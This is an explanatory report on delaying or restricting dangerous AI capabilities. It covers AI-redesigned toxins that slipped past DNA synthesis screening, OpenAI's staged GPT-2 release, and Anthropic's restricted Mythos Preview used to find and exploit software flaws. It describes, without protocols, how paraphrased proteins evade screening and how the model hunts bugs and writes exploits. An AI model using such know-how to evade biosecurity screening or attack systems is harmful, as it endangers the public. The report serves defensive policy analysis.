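Biology laboratories usually order custom DNA from synthesis companies, which make it to a submitted sequence and ship it within days. The companies screen orders because some sequences encode toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers found that AI design tools could rewrite a toxin so that the screening software missed it. They treated the discovery like a software flaw and kept it confidential while the companies fixed the screening. They later gave the most sensitive data to a gatekeeper, a role that no agency had wanted for the H5N1 papers.

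### How DNA companies screen orders

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and DNA encodes their order. That order determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does.

A DNA synthesis company checks both the customer and the sequence. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the sequence check generally relies on similarity to known natural sequences. If an ordered sequence resembles a dangerous one, the company can ask the customer what it is for.

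To screen orders, the companies need reference sequences to compare them with. Government databases of regulated toxins and pathogens are not organised by sequence, according to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in 10 countries, has therefore worked on a shared list of sequences that screening should catch.

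Similarity was a reasonable test while harmful proteins came from nature or were close copies of natural ones. It had already needed one repair, when scientists began rewriting DNA to work better in a particular host cell. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so companies that compared only the DNA had to start comparing the proteins too.

AI design tools can change the protein as well, by proposing a new chain of amino acids that should fold into much the same shape as an existing one. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. The screening software compared sequences, which correspond to the words in this analogy.

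### Whom Microsoft told first

Horvitz wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist who designs proteins, used open-source tools to generate thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer. They then asked the heads of Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the variants through their screening. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that up to 100% of the variants got past the screening.

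Anyone could already download the protein design tools, so Microsoft could not restrict access to them. It could only control who learned that DNA synthesis screening failed to catch sequences designed with them.

A few trusted contacts, some of them in government, were the first people outside the two companies to hear about the finding. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, told Horvitz at the workshop that he probably should not distribute the paper. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the finding the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

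Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a group modelled on a computer emergency response team such as CERT/CC. The group included DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and a biosecurity nonprofit. Jake Beal, whose employer RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, asked the others whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that they might as well tell anyone who could reproduce the experiment within a few hours, because secrecy could not keep the result from such a person for long.

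That is a sensible rule for choosing helpers, but it also shows how fragile the secret was. The experiment was quick and everything it required was public, so someone else could have found the same weakness without a leak.

### Two weeks to repair, two years to publish

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2023 | Date of Horvitz and Wittmann's first report |
| Within one or two weeks | The main screening programs get a first repair |
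| About July 2024 | The group tells the industry consortium's members |
| December 2024 | A preprint describes the problem but leaves out much of the data |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |

Wittmann gave the figure of one or two weeks on the podcast, but Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes 10 months of discreet work. The two figures probably measure different things. The first repair dealt with ricin, and the group then spent months checking whether the same approach worked for other proteins and improving it where it did not.

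Consortium members outside the group heard about the problem only when the broader repair was ready. Diggans says they were grateful that the group had kept it secret until then. But a company that used none of the main programs could not have known for about nine months that its screening needed work, much like the smaller cloud companies before Meltdown and Spectre became public.

By Wittmann's account, the group wrote its first paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what the published version should contain. Software researchers rarely need so long, because a patch makes most of the details safe to release. The repair to DNA synthesis screening still had gaps, and data that would help someone improve the screening could also help someone evade it.

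### What the repaired software catches

The published study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, covers 72 proteins, of which 62 are toxins, mostly under export controls, and 10 come from viruses. The team generated more than 75,000 variants, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The team worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to test and repair their screening methods, according to the journal's summary, reproduced by Horvitz in *The Paraphrase Project*.

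The screening programs' results varied widely before the repair. *Made-to-order bioweapons* reports that one program missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. After the repair, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work, according to Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

The 97% detection rate excludes variants that the team judged less likely to work. The researchers predicted each variant's shape with software, then scored how closely it matched the original and how reliable the prediction was. It makes sense to exclude proteins that would probably do nothing, but nobody made any of the variants, so nobody knows how many are toxic. If few of them work, the original weakness was less dangerous than it looked. But the repaired software may miss more than 3% of real toxins if some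 of the low-scoring variants work.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that a laboratory test would be an important reality check, but that treaties against developing biological weapons might rule it out. Such a test means making the toxin, whereas a software researcher can test an exploit on a spare computer.

The average is also a poor guide to how the weakest program performs, and an attacker can choose where to order. But an attacker does not know which variants a program will miss, so the remaining gap is harder to exploit than a published software flaw. It would become easier to exploit if the team released its results in full.

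### A gatekeeper for the data

Horvitz's team first sent *Science* a manuscript without the most sensitive details. The journal rejected it because readers could not have reproduced the work, according to *The Tech*. The team then arranged to share those details with selected people through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that was already part of the team.

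The restricted material has three levels. The lowest is the redesigned sequences, the middle adds a record of which ones the screening caught, and the highest is the code that produced them. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, says the authors asked whether publishing each item would make an attacker's work easier than starting from public tools. That comparison also let them release more. The *Science* paper contains much that the 2024 preprint left out, and Alexanian says people who had signed voluntary commitments on responsible protein design found the argument more convincing with data.

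Anyone who wants the restricted material must give IBBIS a name, an affiliation and an intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian says that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason should get access, and that people without an institution can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can contest.

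The restrictions have no end date. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* says IBBIS can declassify the material "when risks subside", but gives no test for when that has happened. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the system running permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

The IBBIS system has the third party that Paul Keim proposed after the botulinum dispute, but not his sunset clause. This third party is more independent than the laboratory that withheld the botulinum sequence, but it is not entirely neutral, since Alexanian is one of the study's authors.

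IBBIS's job is also easier than controlling access to the H5N1 methods would have been. The people who most need its data build or test screening software, and a company can install the repair without seeing the data. Laboratories in countries with infected poultry would have needed the flu methods themselves. The system therefore shows that a journal will accept tiered access, but not yet that tiered access works when many countries have a claim to the same dangerous information.

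### Companies that may not screen at all

Better screening software helps only at companies that screen their orders. Big Think reports that, as of December 2025, an IBBIS map listed 69 DNA companies that definitely screened orders, 16 that did not, and more than 600 whose practices were unknown. These company counts do not show what share of the world's synthetic DNA goes unscreened, since large suppliers presumably produce far more DNA than small ones. But someone who wants to avoid screening has reason to look for small suppliers.

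Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut one that does not. Joshua Monrad of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, told Big Think that policy would have to remove that advantage. In 2024 the US government drew up a framework that would direct federally funded researchers to suppliers that screen, but officials were rewriting it when Diggans spoke in October 2025. Even if every company had to screen, each would still see mainly its own orders. A summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026) lists the lack of real-time information sharing between companies as a further gap.

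Diggans thinks the danger is easy to exaggerate. Twist referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years, and he suspects that the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero". The low number of referrals is real evidence that attempts are rare at a large supplier known to screen, but it is weaker evidence about companies that do not screen, because nobody there would notice an attempt. Rarity is also less reassuring here than in computer security, because a single engineered virus could spread around the world, while most computer attacks do limited damage.

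The repair will also become less effective over time. Diggans wants researchers to repeat the study every six months, because the design tools it used were already two years old when *Science* published it. The redesigned proteins still resembled natural ones closely enough for better comparison methods to find them. Alexanian expects that to become less true as tools become able to design proteins for a chosen function without starting from a natural example. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers it a significant challenge to predict which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that static lists of regulated sequences are increasingly inadequate.

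Horvitz proposes updating screening as routinely as Windows is updated. That would require people to keep looking for new weaknesses, but Alexanian sees dozens of new papers on AI and biology each week and perhaps one or two a year that apply AI to biosecurity. IBBIS wants to give developers a regular way to report such weaknesses before they publish. Yassif, of the nonprofit NTI, describes another approach, a new metadata standard that would help DNA suppliers understand what an AI-generated sequence is supposed to do. Honest customers would find this useful, but suppliers would still need a way to check whether the description was true.

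### What counts as a patch in biology

The repair in the Microsoft study was quick because it was a software update. It fixed the screening of DNA orders but left people as vulnerable to ricin as before. If the DNA for a dangerous virus gets past screening, the equivalent of a patch is a vaccine or a drug, which takes much longer to develop.

Chinese scientists' genome sequence of the COVID-19 virus became public on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to succeed in a large trial, on 2 December, just under 11 months later. This was far faster than for any earlier vaccine against a new disease. Under the 100 Days Mission, governments and companies now want to develop a vaccine against a new disease in 100 days. ThePrint describes the mission as relying partly on AI tools.

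| Defence | Time to the first fix | Reaching the people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Screening software, for redesigned ricin | One or two weeks | The wider industry group heard after about nine months |
| Software flaws that Project Zero reported in 2021 | 52 days on average | Organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to patch fully |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 326 days | A year later, more than two in five people worldwide had not had a dose |
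| 100 Days Mission | 100 days, if it succeeds | Mass vaccination would come afterwards |

A 90-day disclosure window, the standard for software vulnerabilities, would have closed before the COVID-19 vaccine was a third of the way to authorisation. Even if the 100 Days Mission succeeded, the window would close 10 days before a vaccine was ready, and before most people could be vaccinated.

AI could shorten only part of vaccine development. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence, and testing and manufacturing took nearly all the remaining time. Software makers also have to test their patches, but they can copy a finished patch at almost no cost and withdraw a bad one, whereas a health agency cannot remove a vaccine from people who have already received it.

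A larger difference is that vaccine developers need to know what they are defending against. Folio's maker can run a flaw-finding model on its own code and get a list of flaws to fix. A hospital with early access to a protein design tool gets no such list, because the tool could help produce many different threats. Developers would need a separate countermeasure for most of them, so six months of early access would not give the population an equivalent gain in protection.

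Defences such as screening, stockpiles of good masks, and early outbreak detection work against many threats. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues for restricting DNA orders to give governments time to build such defences. It predicts that the response to an attack in the near future would otherwise resemble the response to COVID-19, with people isolating at home until a vaccine arrived. This is still an argument for delay, but the delay would have to last for years and would depend on public spending that no AI developer controls.

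### Restrictions without an end date

Defenders cannot finish their work within a short window, so developers of biological AI have turned to lasting restrictions, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that excluding data on viruses and toxins might prevent a tool from producing dangerous designs. Rosa Del Mar says the teams behind Evo 2 and ESM3, two leading biological models, held back or filtered data to reduce their models' ability to design viruses.

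This safeguard works even if someone downloads the model, but it may not last. Much of the missing data is already public, and someone with enough skill could train an open-weight model on it. Leaving out the data also makes the model less useful to people who design vaccines. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) therefore proposes controlling access to a narrow set of pathogen data at the source, while leaving almost all other biological data open. The restrictions would have no fixed end date, but governments would regularly reassess them, so somebody would have to keep justifying the secrecy.

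A second approach is managed access, in which a developer checks users before letting them run a tool. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter checks for riskier tools. Its example is a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. Such a tool would help a vaccine developer but could also help someone design a more dangerous variant. Managed access also lets the developer monitor how people use the tool.

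NTI interviewed more than 20 experts and made fair access its second principle. If only rich institutions pass the checks, countries with the most outbreaks may lose the tools they need to respond. Indonesia raised the same concern over flu samples. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to its pandemic-preparedness platform for researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world. It will have to decide which of these users to trust with the riskiest tools.

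Commercial developers have begun to restrict access in a similar way. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, to trusted partners. In a news article quoted by Currier, a spokesperson said this let the company give verified users more capable systems sooner. According to the article, it was unclear why OpenAI had restricted this model in particular. That makes it hard for outsiders to say what would justify lifting the restriction.

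Only 3% of biological design tools had safeguards in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. It also reports that researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 tools as high-risk, eight of which were open-source. Managed access would come late for many tools, because checking the users of the next version would leave existing copies in circulation.

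NTI's *Risky Business* credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with real but imperfect safeguards on their general-purpose models, and says openly available protein design tools have almost nothing equivalent. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the models' safety tests. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer can keep such safeguards in place after a public release, so that people can use the model for most purposes while its most dangerous biological help stays blocked. The developer therefore does not have to choose a single date on which everything becomes available.

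Deciding what to block is the hard part. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that keyword filters and checks on a model's output are poorly suited to biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. They propose three tiers of customer checks modelled on the rules against money laundering. Wittmann reached a similar view from his own work on screening. He says a person can see that a generated picture is harmful but cannot do the same with a protein, so protection should come more from the whole system of suppliers and users than from the model.

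Customer checks can fail if a trusted scientist turns malicious or loses a password. They also work only where someone controls access, which rules out the eight open-source tools. For those tools, the DNA order is still the point at which someone can check who the customer is.

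## GPT-2: the first staged release of a language model

In February 2019, OpenAI had not yet released its language model GPT-2, and it ended up publishing the model in steps, from a weak version to the full one. This was possible because nobody outside the company could download the model yet, whereas an open-source protein design tool can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who matched GPT-2's quality in about three hours of training for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Although the model is outdated, the case is still useful because OpenAI published what it learned at each step.

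### Four sizes in nine months

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers measure its size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes training it on text from eight million web pages. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time. It also sometimes made errors such as writing about fires burning under water.

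OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. People already did all of this by hand, but the model could make it cheaper. OpenAI therefore published a small version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, training data and training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

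The plan to release larger versions came later. As MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI revised its position in May and began calling its approach a "staged release".

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the first six months |
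| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

After each stage, OpenAI wanted to see how people used the model before releasing a larger one. It also considered how much human help the model needed to write coherently, how soon others might publish a similar model, and how much honest users wanted GPT-2. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions privately with research partners, including four universities and institutes that it named in August.

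### What OpenAI learned

Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group, 72% judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles from the model's output, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version of the model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is weak because it compares each version only with the one before. A developer that takes small enough steps could justify every one of them without asking whether the final model is too convincing.

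Another partner, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, studied deliberate misuse. It trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for those ideologies. The work did not show that any extremists had used the model.

Detection was less encouraging. In August, OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. In November, its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. To see why that is too low, suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them written by GPT-2, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 GPT-2 posts but also flags 49,500 human posts, so humans wrote 84% of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy,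 that share falls to 9%.

OpenAI also watched for misuse. By November it had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse". It acknowledged that it could not see every threat. OpenAI could not monitor people who ran the published versions on their own computers, and a competent spammer would have hidden such use. The smaller versions may also have been too weak to be worth misusing, in which case the lack of observed misuse was weak evidence about the full model.

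### Two students and $50,000

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a full-size version. Hugging Face, a language software company, had adopted a similar staged approach. So had the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which developed a similar model named Grover. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible.

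Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had never worked on language models. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data using a method OpenAI had described, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices, through a research programme. On most of the datasets they tried, the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

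The students argued that secrecy protected little because many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best tool for countering machine-written text. They had also tried several times, without success, to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions.

The public therefore waited about six months for a model of GPT-2's full size, although OpenAI took nine to release its own. OpenAI held its version back until November, when even larger models were available, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. This last part of the delay gave the public almost no protection.

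The earlier restraint failed differently from the embargoes on software flaws, because the students had no secret to leak and had not promised anyone they would stay silent. OpenAI's paper and Grover's code gave them most of what they needed, so the delay depended on everyone who could get $50,000 of computing choosing not to replicate the model.

### False alarm or useful rehearsal

Much of the criticism concerned how OpenAI had presented the danger. The digital rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up, and thought the company's release strategy could have been much better whether or not it was right to withhold the model. *OpenAI*, an essay in The Gradient urging the company to publish the model, describes a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found GPT-2's text astoundingly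 humanlike but still called such a headline overwrought.

Headline writers were less careful than OpenAI was in its announcement. But a company that gets attention by withholding its product has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and outsiders could not test OpenAI's fears without the full model.

*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that the decision also annoyed many researchers, because they could not reproduce OpenAI's results without the code and detailed training information. The Brown students came close anyway, but they had free access to $50,000 of computing, which few students have.

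The main defence of the staged release was that AI developers needed practice in releasing models cautiously. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argues that AI research can make sustainable progress only if developers consider how people might misuse what they release. Practising on GPT-2 had little downside. If the model was harmless, the public lost a few months with the largest version, and developers were already building chatbots and a code-completion tool on the smaller ones. If OpenAI had waited for a model it knew to be dangerous, it would have had to work out agreements with partners and ways to monitor misuse when mistakes could do much more harm.

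OpenAI later became more critical of its decision. In a 2025 document quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it gives GPT-2 as an example of caution "disproportionate to" the "apparent power" of the systems of the time. OpenAI says it has since adopted "iterative deployment", which means using what it learns from the current system to make the next one safe. Mowshowitz warns against dismissing the 2019 decision as silly without understanding exactly why it was a mistake.

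Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The 2019 record largely supports him. OpenAI released one version, watched how people used it and then decided on the next, which is close to what it now calls iterative deployment.

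Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, drew a different lesson in 2024. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he warns that people who imagine a future risk struggle to judge how severe its effects will be, which is a problem if they use the risk to justify policy now. He still supports OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI's effects more systematically. GPT-2 fits his warning, since OpenAI correctly foresaw that machines would write convincing text but found no strong evidence of the harm it feared from this model.

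### Watching is not repairing

OpenAI's updates from 2019 describe surveys, detectors, sample texts and a standard agreement for sharing models. They do not mention a social network, email provider or newspaper that used the nine months to strengthen its defences. The detector was the closest thing to a patch. OpenAI published a basic one in May, but released the version that caught 95% of the full model's text at the same time as that model, so nobody could install it beforehand. OpenAI also said this version was not accurate enough to use alone.

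The risk from GPT-2 came from people's willingness to believe well-written text, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the debate on publishing AI research had borrowed too much from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, but publishing AI research may not, partly because there may be no adequate defence. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) is an early example of the comparison with computer security.

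A delay can therefore serve as an observation window, when the holder learns what a tool does and how people use it, and as a repair window, when defenders use the tool, or knowledge of it, to fix what attackers could exploit. GPT-2's delay was an observation window, and the months before Folio's fictional flaw becomes public are a repair window.

The two kinds of window require giving access to different people. A developer who wants to observe misuse has to let a wide range of people use the tool, perhaps in a weaker form, and can close the window once it knows enough to decide what to do next. Software makers who need to repair their products must have the tool at full strength while attackers do not have it, and the window should stay open until users have installed the fixes. An observation window can therefore succeed without making the public any less vulnerable.

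Staged releases also have no standard time frame, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The quality of the observation depends on who does it, and OpenAI chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that outside auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access. Such a board would make the observations more credible, but it would not fix any problems they revealed.

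### From downloads to structured access

OpenAI used model size as a proxy for danger, but a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, including harmless work. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, treats GPT-2 as a case of selective disclosure, where a developer publishes some information and withholds the rest. He argues that selective disclosure has no "sweet spot" for dual-use software, because users either know too little to run it or know enough to use it however they like.

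His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft's researchers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users got no text at all without that code, but they could find a substitute online and then use the chatbot without limits.

Shevlane's alternative, structured access, resembles the managed access that NTI recommends for biological tools. People use a model through a website or an API, an interface for other programs, but never receive a copy that they could alter to remove the developer's controls.

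OpenAI moved to this arrangement in 2020 with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Approved users could have GPT-3 pick out keywords from a passage but could not use it for spam. OpenAI considered riskier uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI could keep observing how the model was used after release and narrow or withdraw access if it saw something alarming. Shevlane notes that OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the change.

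One objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power, especially when the developer profits from selling access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that publishing a model gives each user freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. This is a fair point, but it does not answer the objection until an outside body sets rules. Structured access also prevents researchers from inspecting the model freely, although Shevlane suggests that developers could run outside researchers' tests for them.

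Structured access can still fail if a model leaks or others build their own version. In 2022, Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its servers, but the model's weights (its parameters) leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The Brown students replicated GPT-2 without its files, so an interface would not have stopped them.

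Some users also have good reasons to need their own copy of a model. In April 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for the company's first open language model since GPT-2. He said some customers wanted to adapt a model to specialised tasks, run it on their own machines or keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

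## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it let about 50 organisations use the model through an interface to look for flaws in important software. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 mainly to watch what people did with it, whereas Glasswing was meant to get flaws fixed. Seven months later, the project had produced far more reports of flaws than software maintainers had managed to resolve.

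### What the model could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not train it specifically to attack software. They think its ability to do so came from general progress in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

To search for flaws, the model first ranks each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy reads the code, identifies a possible weakness and runs the program to test it. It then writes either a bug report with a demonstration or a note that it found nothing. A final copy throws out reports that are correct but trivial.

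About a thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

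The bigger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 produced working Firefox exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced them 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this skill as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Defenders use exploits to prove that a flaw is real, but attackers need them much more.

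The best independent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, puts the model's success rate at 73% on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

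A newer version finished the same simulation in six of 10 attempts and finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both simulations were easier than a real attack because the model started inside the network, nobody defended it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results therefore support the claim that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network, but it might still fail against a well-defended one.

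### Who got access

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people first worried, but they are now a standard defensive tool. They think attackers could still gain the advantage for a while if AI companies release such models carelessly. The developer Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

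The 11 outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

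At the cost of the OpenBSD search, $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches. The donations were only 4% of that sum, although an open-source group needs cash to hire someone to deal with the results.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. This brought the total to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

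Choosing partners this way protects many people per partner, but it favours large organisations. Just Security describes European allies as sidelined, and mentions reports that the Trump administration had resisted an earlier plan to add 70 organisations. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours open markets, argues that restricted access leaves smaller defenders exposed while attackers use whatever other models they can get. Its example is a bank that could scan its own source code. A small hospital, however, mostly runs software that only its suppliers can patch, so it may benefit more from their access than from its own.

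Just Security reported that at least one unauthorised group got in through a vendor despite the restrictions. At the invented leak rate used earlier for embargoes, 0.1% per organisation per month, 50 partners would have about a 10% chance of at least one breach in two months, and 200 partners about 33%. Counting only partners leaves out other ways in, such as vendors. Such a breach is easier to contain than the theft of EternalBlue because Anthropic can close an account, leaving the intruders with only the output they had already obtained.

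### From candidate to patch

Glasswing's partners mostly search their own software and deal with the results themselves. Anthropic has separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and tracks those findings on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

A finding starts as a candidate, meaning a crash or suspected flaw that no person has checked. In the next step, called triage, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The report then goes to the maintainers, who look after the project's code. If they agree the flaw is real, they write and release a patch. They may also publish an advisory, a public notice that usually carries an identifying number. Anthropic publishes the details once its disclosure window closes, normally 90 days after the report or about 45 days after a patch.

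One flaw that has been through this process was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so that a fake bank site would look genuine. The maintainers patched the flaw, which is now listed publicly as CVE-2026-5194.

Most findings have not reached that stage. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a public mailing list, records the May figures for reports, projects and patches. The May figure for checked reports comes from *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

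| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent after an expert check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the totals grew by an average of 91 candidates, 21 reports and three patches a day. The number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The November totals include findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

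Triage is the first bottleneck. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009. Yet only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers through this review. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates or already known to the maintainers. Anthropic says many were real flaws that it lacked the capacity to report.

Most reports went out without the outside check. Anthropic sends some findings directly, including to maintainers who ask for them unchecked, and warns that these may include false positives. The firms' 94% confirmation rate is therefore weak evidence of the accuracy of the 3,225 reports sent this way.

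The second bottleneck is patching, though the count of 629 is probably too low. In its update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explains that some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then has to use Claude to search for the patch. Many reports were also less than 90 days old when Anthropic counted.

Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Even a complete count of patches would not show how many users had installed them.

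### The hash ledger

Anthropic could not publish details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so outsiders could not directly check its claims. It partly addressed this by publishing a hash of each finding it had reported or planned to report. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different code, and nobody can practically recover the document from the code.

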